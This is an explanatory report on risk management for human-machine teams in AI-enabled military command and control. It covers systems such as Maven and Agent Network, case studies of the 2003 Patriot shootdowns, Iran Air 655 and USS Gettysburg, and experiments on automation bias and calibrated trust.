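# Risk management for human-machine combat teams in AI-enabled military command and control

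## What are human-machine combat teams, and where is AI used in command and control?

A human-machine combat team is a group of people and AI-enabled systems that share interdependent tasks in a military operation, with one member's output serving as another's input. For example, software marks vehicles on a video, an analyst judges what they are, and a planner works from that judgement. Such a team can be a pilot flying with several uncrewed aircraft, or a headquarters staff of two hundred sharing the same software. Headquarters matter most for risk because commanders there decide whom to attack, with what and when.

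Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment that make it possible. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, start from the US Department of Defense's definition and separate command from control. Command sets the intent and the starting conditions, such as an order to take a bridge by Thursday while keeping the road open for civilians. Control changes the conditions as events unfold. If the bridge turns out to be mined, for example, the division sends engineers first and delays the attack by a day. The definition does not specify who or what performs either function, so one can describe a machine taking over part of the work without first settling whether military doctrine permits it.

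### One decision in a headquarters

US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed the best-known model of a military decision, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). He held that the side that completes the loop faster gains an advantage because its opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed. For example, a division headquarters might be hunting for rocket launchers that have been firing on its troops.

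Observation begins when a drone films a lorry under trees beside a road. Detection software, which scans far more video than a shift of analysts could watch, draws a box round the lorry and labels it a probable launcher. An analyst then reviews the clip.

To orient the staff, other software maps the sighting alongside the positions of friendly troops, recent radar tracks of rocket fire, and sites that nobody may attack. A language model may draft a paragraph summarising the past day's reports. The intelligence officer then has to decide whether the sighting is a launcher, a decoy, or a lorry carrying flour. That judgement depends on experience and context, and it affects what the staff look for next.

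To support the decision, software lists the weapons within range, with their flight times and expected blast. The US Air Force calls this step "match effectors", and in 2025 it held an event in Las Vegas to design AI tools for it, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader*. A legal adviser checks the proposal. The commander then approves it, refuses it, or asks for another drone pass. If the commander approves, the network carries the order to an artillery battery, the crew fires, the drone films the result, and the process repeats.

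Richard and colleagues point out that the model follows one decision-maker through a sequence but leaves out where that person's authority ends, how a division deals with the corps above it, and how information passes between them. NATO's version splits the sequence more finely, into collecting, decision-making and effecting around a connecting function, but leaves out the same things. In the invented case, an officer at corps headquarters might know about an aid delivery on that road and have no reason to tell the division.

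### Narrow, generative and agentic AI

All the software in that headquarters was decision support. It filtered information, made predictions or recommended actions, while a person formally decided. But decision-support systems can use quite different types of AI.

Narrow AI does one kind of task. For example, the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for targeting and mapping the battlefield, uses narrow AI to detect objects in images. Such a model only labels images, so its users at least know what it is for.

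Generative AI produces text, images or plans. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial models, a staff officer can use Gemini or ChatGPT to summarize reports or draft a briefing. These models will produce an answer to almost any question, even when they have no sound basis for one. In a report on decision-support systems, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned that flexible tools without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse.

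Agentic AI pursues a goal over many steps. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes an agent as a model with scaffolding, meaning tools, memory and planning loops. The military example is Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. Richard and colleagues describe a more ambitious, hypothetical system that receives a campaign objective and assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subordinate agents. It combines their answers into courses of action, remembers earlier sessions, and revises the options as the enemy moves, without waiting for a request. They treat agency as a matter of degree, so no sharp line separates a chatbot with a search tool from an agent.

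Agents can also change how a headquarters works without anyone deciding to change it. Richard and colleagues use a scheme from the command theorists David Alberts and Richard Hayes, which describes any C2 arrangement by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. An agent that chooses which sensors and databases to consult partly determines what the commander will know, and so takes over a decision right that a member of staff used to hold.

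### In the loop and on the loop

Armed forces usually describe a person's control over a system as *in the loop* or *on the loop*. A person in the loop must approve an action before the system can take it, as when a commander has to approve each strike. A person on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop it, as when a sailor supervises a ship's close-in gun set to fire automatically at incoming missiles.

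By its makers' account Agent Network keeps people in the loop. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* contains the assurance that it "does not autonomously select or strike targets". (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

Both phrases describe one step of the work, but people often apply them to a whole system. In the lorry example, the commander is in the loop for the shot, but nobody is in the loop for the thousands of video frames in which the detector found nothing, or for the database that an agent did not query. Approval can also involve little scrutiny, since automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, affects even people who have full authority to refuse. Richard and colleagues therefore do not treat the presence of an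 operator as proof of oversight.

### Loss, hazard and risk

A *loss* is an outcome that those responsible want to prevent. If the lorry is carrying flour and three aid workers, the workers' deaths would be a loss.

A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss in some conditions. Here the hazard is that the headquarters holds an approved order to strike a lorry that it has wrongly identified. Nobody has died yet, and nobody may die if the lorry drives off, the rocket misses, or someone checks the video again and calls off the strike. Those conditions depend partly on luck, but the headquarters can prevent the mistaken approval by the way it works. Staff who record only losses will also fail to learn from mistaken approvals that happened to cause no harm.

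*Risk* combines how likely a loss is with how bad it would be. If the staff put the chance that the lorry is civilian at one in twenty, and a strike would kill the three people inside, the expected loss is 3 × 1/20, or 0.15 civilian deaths. The hard part is estimating the probability. If the detector was never trained on this model of lorry, or the intelligence is a month old, nobody knows the right figure, and the precise-looking result hides that. A statement of risk therefore has to include the uncertainty in its inputs.

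### What is in use at the end of 2026

Maven, built by Palantir Technologies, is in operational use. It combines detections from drone video with satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and supply data (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). By March 2026 every US combatant command, a headquarters responsible for a region or function, was using it, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The war with Iran, which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury, took place between those two counts. Since 1 October the Marine Corps has been extending accounts to authorised personnel at every level.

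The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had also replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). In a memo of 9 March, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, a status that brings stable funding (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

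GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, is also in use, on a far larger scale. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, cites Mazol's figures that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026 and about half a million were using it nearly every day. Early in 2025, roughly 80,000 people in the department used any generative AI. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher count a day after Harper. The two figures cannot both be current, since one week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever logged in. By either count, most of the workforce has tried it.

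The portal's two million users show that military staffs already use generative AI, but not all of them are using it to choose targets. The portal began as help with back-office work, and in September officials still described bringing frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks as a plan. By April the workforce had also used the portal to build 100,000 agents. One Pentagon intelligence security official thought that governing all the agents across the department would be nearly impossible, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

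The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is only partly in the field. It is a stack of four layers: transport (the communications links), infrastructure (servers and computing), data, and applications. Two divisions experimented with it for more than a year, and in July 2026 the Army tested it in the Mojave Desert, where some of the hardware had problems in the heat. III Armored Corps is now receiving only the transport and infrastructure layers, according to DefenseScoop's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026). The data and application layers, which any decision software needs, are to follow. I Corps, which covers the Pacific, was due to start on the full stack in October. Its commander wants the whole corps equipped by the end of fiscal 2027 but told reporters that the pace depends on money, according to *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends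 on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026).

Agent Network is one of the announced systems. The Pentagon says it "launched" the project, with Palantir and a newer firm, Lumbra, as contractors and three regional commands as partners. In the same announcement, it promises testing "throughout development and fielding" but gives no date for operational use.

Outside the United States, NATO has bought its own version of Maven. SHAPE, the alliance's military headquarters in Belgium, announced the purchase in April 2025 and said the system's applications included large language models and older machine learning. Like Agent Network, Britain's "digital targeting web" is a planned system, which the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised would connect sensors with weapons by 2027.

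### Why armed forces want it

The first argument for AI is the volume of information that commanders must handle. At the operational level, the level of whole campaigns, they have to integrate it quickly and make life-and-death decisions from it, and CSET names this as the main source of their interest in AI. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, which is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Staffs probably could not prepare strikes at that rate by hand.

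Opponents have also become faster. In Ukraine, even a faint radio signal can bring a drone attack on a unit within minutes, so a headquarters that needs an hour to decide may be too slow. Delay also causes casualties, because a real launcher elsewhere keeps firing while the division studies the lorry.

Human-machine teams can also protect a military's own people. An uncrewed aircraft can fly into air defences that would kill a pilot, and a smaller staff with fewer antennas is harder to find and quicker to move. The Department of War also promises that Agent Network will reduce the risk to civilians. This could well happen if, for example, the software brings up a note about an aid delivery that a tired officer missed.

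These are serious reasons, and an armed force that refuses such tools also runs risks. However, the public evidence for them is mostly about output. The figure of 13,000 strikes, for example, comes with no error rate. If staffs had misidentified one target in a thousand, a rate chosen only for illustration, thirteen of those strikes would have hit the wrong thing. CSET adds that physical laws can be used to predict where a rocket will land, but no accurate models exist for predicting what people will do, and more data will not change this. The case for AI is therefore strongest for finding and sorting, and weakest for predicting what the enemy will do next.

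### Comprehension, acceptance and management

Anyone who puts such a team to work has three tasks, and they are easy to run together.

*Risk comprehension* is knowing which hazards exist, how they arise and how uncertain that knowledge is. Experience with people is a poor guide to what an AI system can do. An officer who can do a hard task can nearly always do an easy one, and commanders rely on that without thinking about it. Nichols cites results from the evaluation group METR in which one Anthropic model solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Comprehension also has to cover the whole headquarters, including the corps officer who never mentioned the aid delivery, and methods from systems theory such as STPA, a form of hazard analysis, aim to provide that coverage.

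*Risk acceptance* is an authorised person's decision to operate with a known remaining risk. The division commander might accept video that is up to an hour old because the launchers kill soldiers every day. A commander who does not know about the delay has not accepted the risk. Someone must also answer for the decision. Nichols argues that answerability passes to a person ordered into a position but not to an agent given an order, so the commander must own every authority and risk. At the programme level, the owner of a risk can be hard to identify. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November 2026 Pentagon spokespeople would not say who directs Maven. The office responsible for Maven had just been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, under an order that replaces the term "AI" across the federal government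 and marks no technical change.

*Risk management* is the work of finding, reducing, accepting and monitoring risk, and it continues after a system enters service. An agent that keeps a memory may differ somewhat from the system tested a month earlier, and Richard and colleagues conclude that fielding one becomes a continuing decision. CSET recommends regularly certifying the units that use decision support and recording system flaws and user mistakes. In the example, the division would record that the supposed launcher was a flour lorry, even though the lorry was unharmed, and find out which step let the mistake through before the detector marks another vehicle.

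## Why can a team cause an accident when every part works as designed?

### Reliability and safety

A part is *reliable* if it does what its specification requires, and a system is *safe* if it avoids losses. A team can have either property without the other. Suppose the detector in the division headquarters labels lorries as accurately as its contract requires, the network delivers the picture within a second, and the analyst follows the checklist. The headquarters can still order a strike on a lorry carrying flour, because the checklist covers the vehicle's shape and nobody's job includes asking what it carries. Conversely, a detector that breaks down completely may harm nobody if the staff notice and go back to watching the video themselves.

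Engineers often estimate the reliability of a chain by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts. If five parts must all work, and each works 99 times in 100, the whole chain works about 95 times in 100 (0.99⁵). This helps to find weak parts, but it counts a failure only when something breaks, so the strike on the flour lorry would count as a success.

Nancy Leveson, who developed the STAMP accident model, argues that safety depends on how the whole system is controlled, not just on how reliable its components are. In *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, Vuletić (2026) applies her argument to armed forces and concludes that automation mostly redistributes risk by changing who holds authority and information.

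The distinction also affects who gets blamed. Ding (2024) points out in *Machine Failing* that investigators usually say software failed only when the code doesn't meet its written requirements. By that standard, the US Navy could blame the crew and report that the software had worked flawlessly when the destroyer John S. McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

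In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. Such systems have two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that the parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. *Tight coupling* means that one event follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled. If two departments book the same hall, staff have time to fix the mistake before the lecture. An air-defence battery's radar, identification equipment and launchers can all interact with one another and with neighbouring batteries within a minute.

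Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. He doubted that reorganising would help, because an organisation cannot fully meet the demands of both tight coupling and complexity. Tight coupling requires central authority and rehearsed responses, since there is no time for discussion, while complexity requires people on the spot who can work out what is happening and depart from the plan. Extra safety devices may not help either, because each one adds parts that can interact.

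Researchers on *high-reliability organisations* replied that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled technology for years with few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control, and credited long training, redundancy (several people watch the same landing, and any of them can call it off) and a culture in which people report their own mistakes. Authority in these organisations follows rank in routine work, but in an emergency it passes to whoever knows most about the problem.

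The evidence does not settle whether Perrow or the high-reliability researchers are right. Perrow's theory is hard to refute because a system with a clean record may not have had its accident yet. Many of the military operations in the high-reliability studies were not combat. Ding notes that safety did not have to compete with other goals on the aircraft carriers in those studies, whereas a missile crew may die if it waits to be certain.

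Redundancy also depends on people making their mistakes independently. If three people each miss one error in ten, and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same error only once in a thousand times. But if all three are looking at the same wrong track on the same network, they can all miss the error as often as one time in ten.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army used its Patriot air and missile defence system to stop ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a US F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

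Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened next.

Patriot's computer classifies objects by their flight path and other features. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they were based on the many types that exist worldwide. The Tornado's descent met these criteria, so the crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery.

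**Missing identification.** Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers a radio query with a code. The battery sent a query in Mode 4, the encrypted version, and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used.

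The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This may be why they had no Mode 1 codes. It also limited their view of the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their drills focused on generic threats and covered little about Iraq's own weapons or false alarms. The crew fired, but if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

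This accident is not a pure example because the transponder had failed, but that was the only broken piece of equipment among the eight contributory factors that the British board listed. The pilot had followed the published speed and height, the computer had applied its criteria, and the crew had acted within their rules of engagement. US investigators agreed that the crew had followed those rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). There was a procedure for flying home without a working transponder, but the aircrew could use it only if they knew that theirs had stopped.

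#### The operating mode

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks firing by default suited Safeguard but not the crowded lower sky where Patriot operates.

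In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged 9 missiles. Suppose a classifier recognises every real missile and mislabels only one friendly sortie in a thousand. It would raise 9 true alarms and 41 false ones, so about four in five would be wrong. In a war with 900 enemy missiles and 900 friendly sorties, the same classifier would raise 900 true alarms and about one false one. The classifier would be equally reliable in both wars, but a crew that trusted it would be reasonably safe only in the second.

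#### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby to prevent them from firing.

On 2 April a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the command centre accepted the report. A second battery, nearer the front, then reported it too. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary, which found that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". Hawley attributes the track to radar interference, and Ding explains that Patriot radars working close together could create such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. If so, the second report did not confirm the first, because both may have had the same cause.

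The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile, but found Lieutenant Nathan White's Navy F/A-18 and killed him.

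The official summary says that the centre ordered the launch. This and Hawley's account can both be true if the director's words had the effect of an order to fire but were not meant as one. Hawley knew the details because he led the Army laboratory's study of the shootdowns, but he had also warned against the automatic mode in 1992 and might be inclined to see his warning confirmed. If he is right, the standby rule, which was meant to prevent a repeat of the Tornado accident, helped to cause this one by giving a routine command a second meaning.

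Hawley draws on both theories. He calls such incidents normal accidents in Perrow's sense. He also says that Patriot units fell short of high reliability because the Army reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War.

The ghost track and the double meaning of "ready" were hard to foresee, but the Tornado accident was not. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and the Army had neither corrected the problem nor covered it in operator training.

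After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriots launched nothing more in that war and so hit no more friendly aircraft. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission, and Hawley thinks the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat.

### Iran Air 655

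On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter. The equipment came closer to working as its designers intended than Patriot did. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft accurately, and its data showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. They had about four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

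The display showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work that out in their heads or on a scratch pad by comparing readings from different times.

Operators may also have confused track numbers, according to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway that Ding cites. The airliner was first track 4474. Aegis then seems to have merged it automatically with another ship's track under the number 4131, and 4474 went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who asked about 4474 would then have heard about a descending aircraft. The reconstruction is not certain, and some analysts think operators misread the airliner's falling distance as falling altitude.

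The exchange of numbers looks like the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. Ding replies that designers who let a computer reassign track numbers should have expected confusion, and should at least have made the computer alert the operator.

### Choices made years earlier

Ding argues more broadly that both theories start too late, because they look at how armed forces use a system after acquiring it. By then, contractors and procurement officials have made most of the decisions that matter for safety. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that put 70 to 90 percent of those decisions in the concept stage.

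Military software has usually followed a "waterfall" model, which moves in order from requirements to design, development, testing and fielding. Operators first try the system near the end, when developers have already missed the chance to learn how crews will use it. By then a confusing display is expensive to change, and even known faults may remain.

For Aegis, Ding relies on Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of such a system. In the 1970s, Jaffe argued unsuccessfully for displaying how fast altitude was changing. He recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting that lasted a few hours. Memories of having been right are weak evidence, but Ding also cites a government audit whose interviews ended four months before the shootdown. The audit found that Aegis crews could guess the direction and timing of the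 threats in their tests.

An earlier Patriot accident shows what can happen when developers don't know how crews use a system. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran after a timing error spoiled Patriot's tracking. The error grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of it and had written a correction, but had given it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart.

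The McCain collision, which killed ten sailors, fits the same pattern. The Navy had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting its own human-factors experts. When it surveyed crews afterwards, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

Ding contrasts this with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software unit, had built the flight-planning tool in short cycles with its users. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the unit repaired it within 12 hours.

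There is good evidence that development choices contributed to these accidents, but it does not establish how much they raise the risk in general, because Ding studied three accidents and one success, all American, and did not count the waterfall systems that ran for years without harm. He also concedes that Kessel Run's record covers one mission, and that frequent releases may not suit systems such as nuclear command. A faulty update to an air-defence system can cause it to shoot down an aircraft, which is worse than the stranded aircraft that a failed planning tool can cause.

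A later Aegis accident supports both Ding and his rivals. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both crews survived. Several parts had failed. The ship's IFF and data link worked only intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was down, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy later found the IFF problem on other ships too, and spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. But Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group, and the Navy, in a statement quoted by Janes, blamed a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Research on high reliability would predict these causes.

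Such accidents still happen. On 4 December 2026, a US aircraft brought down an American F-16 in the Middle East, and the pilot ejected. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the military attributed the accident to "incorrect targeting". That phrase could apply whether a part failed or every part of the team worked as designed.

### How AI changes a command without an order

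Commanders can set all three of Alberts and Hayes's dimensions (decision rights, interaction and information) by order, but the command arrangement can also change without one. For example, the Patriot battery in Kuwait received its communications equipment late, so the crew had less information and fewer people to talk to, and in practice decided alone.

AI can have the same effect in a headquarters where nothing has gone wrong. Suppose software ranks 200 possible targets and the commander has time to look at only 20. The commander still approves every strike, as the regulations require. But the ranking has in practice ruled out the other 180, a decision the intelligence staff used to make, and no document records this transfer of decision rights.

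AI can also change how people in the team interact. An analyst who used to telephone the corps headquarters about an odd sighting can now get an immediate answer from a language model. During the call, the corps officer might also have mentioned the aid delivery. Once the calls stop, the two officers no longer learn what the other knows, and neither would see this as a software fault.

Shared software gives everyone the same information, including its mistakes. Vuletić describes a system that labels ambiguous sensor data as hostile movement. Once the label appears on screens at several levels of command, staffs treat it as the starting point and forget how uncertain the original signal was. The two Patriot batteries reinforced each other's error in much the same way, with far simpler technology. Vuletić makes a conceptual argument for how this could happen but has no data on how often it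 does.

Some of these changes come from the people who install the software. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, study AI advice on whether to go to war. They argue that discussion of failures concentrates on "design faults" and "user error" and neglects the integrators who fit a system into an organisation. An integrator might set the detector to hide any sighting with a confidence below 80 percent to keep the screen readable, but the analyst will then never examine those sightings. A safety review that works from the organisation chart will miss this change, because the chart still shows the analyst examining everything.

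### Can a machine cope with a war it has not seen?

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) raises a more basic objection to AI in command. Machine learning is inductive: it finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, so it does worse where data are scarce or misleading. War creates both conditions because each war differs from the last and the enemy tries to change the rules. Johnson argues that people can also reason abductively, finding the best explanation for a few odd facts, and that they bring experience and moral judgement to what Boyd called orientation. He adds that limiting AI to tactical decisions would not contain the problem, because small decisions in the field can have strategic effects.

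*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* supports part of this by examining where AI has succeeded. Commercial systems operate with plentiful data and stable institutions, and war offers much less of both. The article revives an argument by the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on software for President Reagan's missile shield. He argued that such software must make assumptions about enemy weapons, that the enemy could change those weapons on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the system realistically beforehand. Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles were one such assumption.

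But people do badly in new situations too. Johnson grants that human judgement is "far from perfect" and claims only that it offers "a sporting chance". Hawley thinks the rote drills that Patriot crews practised made them brittle in the same sense as the algorithms. In the Vincennes case, Navy investigators blamed "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting evidence to an attack that one already expects. Later studies put more weight on overload and poor displays. But if the Navy investigators were right, the crew were reasoning abductively and settled on the wrong explanation. Commanders need to know whether a given team does better with the machine or without it, and they cannot learn that from an argument about the nature of induction.

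AI has also changed since Johnson wrote. His description no longer fits the strongest general models, which by 2026 had solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. Systems trained on past examples can therefore solve some new problems, although his description still fits a narrow detector that has learned to label lorries from a fixed set of images.

Johnson's objection still holds in a narrower form, since success in mathematics is weak evidence of how a model would perform in a new kind of war. Mathematicians can check a proof before anyone relies on it, but a commander with a minute to decide has little chance to check a model's answer. An enemy also adapts to defeat its opponent, as Parnas warned, which a mathematical problem does not do.

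Sometimes nobody can check the answer, even afterwards. Müller and colleagues make this point about the decision to start a war, because nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise. It also applies to smaller decisions, such as the division destroying the lorry on a model's advice. If no one reaches the wreck, the staff will record the lorry as a destroyed launcher, and the model's developers may count that as a success.

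## When do commanders and staff rely too much or too little on AI advice?

Staff who never find out whether their software was right cannot learn how far to rely on it, so some will follow its bad advice and others will reject it when it is right.

### Automation bias, under-reliance and calibrated trust

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. An analyst makes an error of commission by accepting the software's label "launcher" when the video shows sacks of flour, and an error of omission by overlooking a real launcher because the software raised no alert. Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards because nobody made a decision that an investigator could examine.

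Automation bias grows partly out of good experience. Someone who has checked a system a hundred times and found one mistake learns that checking is rarely worth the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more errors from automation bias when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A more accurate system can therefore bring less benefit than its makers expect. Suppose a detector is wrong 10 times in 100 and its users catch 80% of the mistakes, so 2 get through. A better detector is wrong only twice in 100, but its users have relaxed and catch only 30% of the mistakes, so 1.4 get through. The detector's errors have fallen by 80%, but the team's have fallen by only 30%.

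Under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) review earlier research and report that people trust a system less after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. People who are confident of their own ability also tend to dismiss a system's advice.

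Policy has concentrated on automation bias. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that asks them to train personnel against automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think that under-reliance can do as much harm but gets less attention, because people blame a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act. For example, if staff dismiss a true alert about an enemy launcher, it keeps firing at their troops.

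One account treats the USS Vincennes incident as a case of under-reliance, in which Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that output. Ding's account puts more of the blame on the display. If Ding is right, the main problem was that the crew never received the correct identification in a usable form.

*Calibrated trust* lies between relying too much and too little on AI advice. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) uses a definition from research on industrial automation, in which trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. For example, users of a detector that works well by day and badly at night should rely on it more by day. Users who trust it equally at all hours may look well calibrated on average, although they trust it too little by day and too much at night.

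To test calibration, researchers usually change how trustworthy a system is and measure whether people's reliance changes with it. But reliance is a behaviour, and it can differ from trust, which is an attitude. For example, an officer who distrusts the software may still follow its advice because he has no time to check it.

*Situation awareness* is a person's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People build it by working through the evidence, so they can lose it when software does that work for them. An analyst who has watched a road for a week may know that flour lorries use it every Tuesday. An analyst who has seen only a detector's alerts will not know this, and so may have no grounds for contradicting the detector even if they distrust it.

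### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and some features were partly or wholly hidden.

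After each first answer, a "team member" usually offered a recommendation, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, harder rounds raised that rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by about 1.7 points. People deferred more to a human than to an AI when the adviser was described as well tested, but more to the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing, perhaps because they expected a partly trained analyst to perform worse than partly trained software.

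The researchers scored people's background in AI from their knowledge, familiarity and experience. The main finding was that people with a moderate background were the most likely to change an answer on an AI's advice. Their predicted chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence, since these people know enough to think they understand AI but too little to recognise its limits. If this explanation is right, the Pentagon should be concerned, because most of its workforce has only recently started using generative AI.

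However, a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. The percentages on the curve combine good and bad advice, and participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested adviser. There is also little data at the top of the knowledge scale, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people's background affects their reliance on AI than that people in the middle of the scale rely on it too much.

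### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. They describe this as the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. To separate mistakes from sensible changes of mind, they counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

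| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change despite correct AI advice, as a share of rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did. The last row gives the best estimate of the risk because it covers only rounds where the AI was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background, and attitudes toward AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

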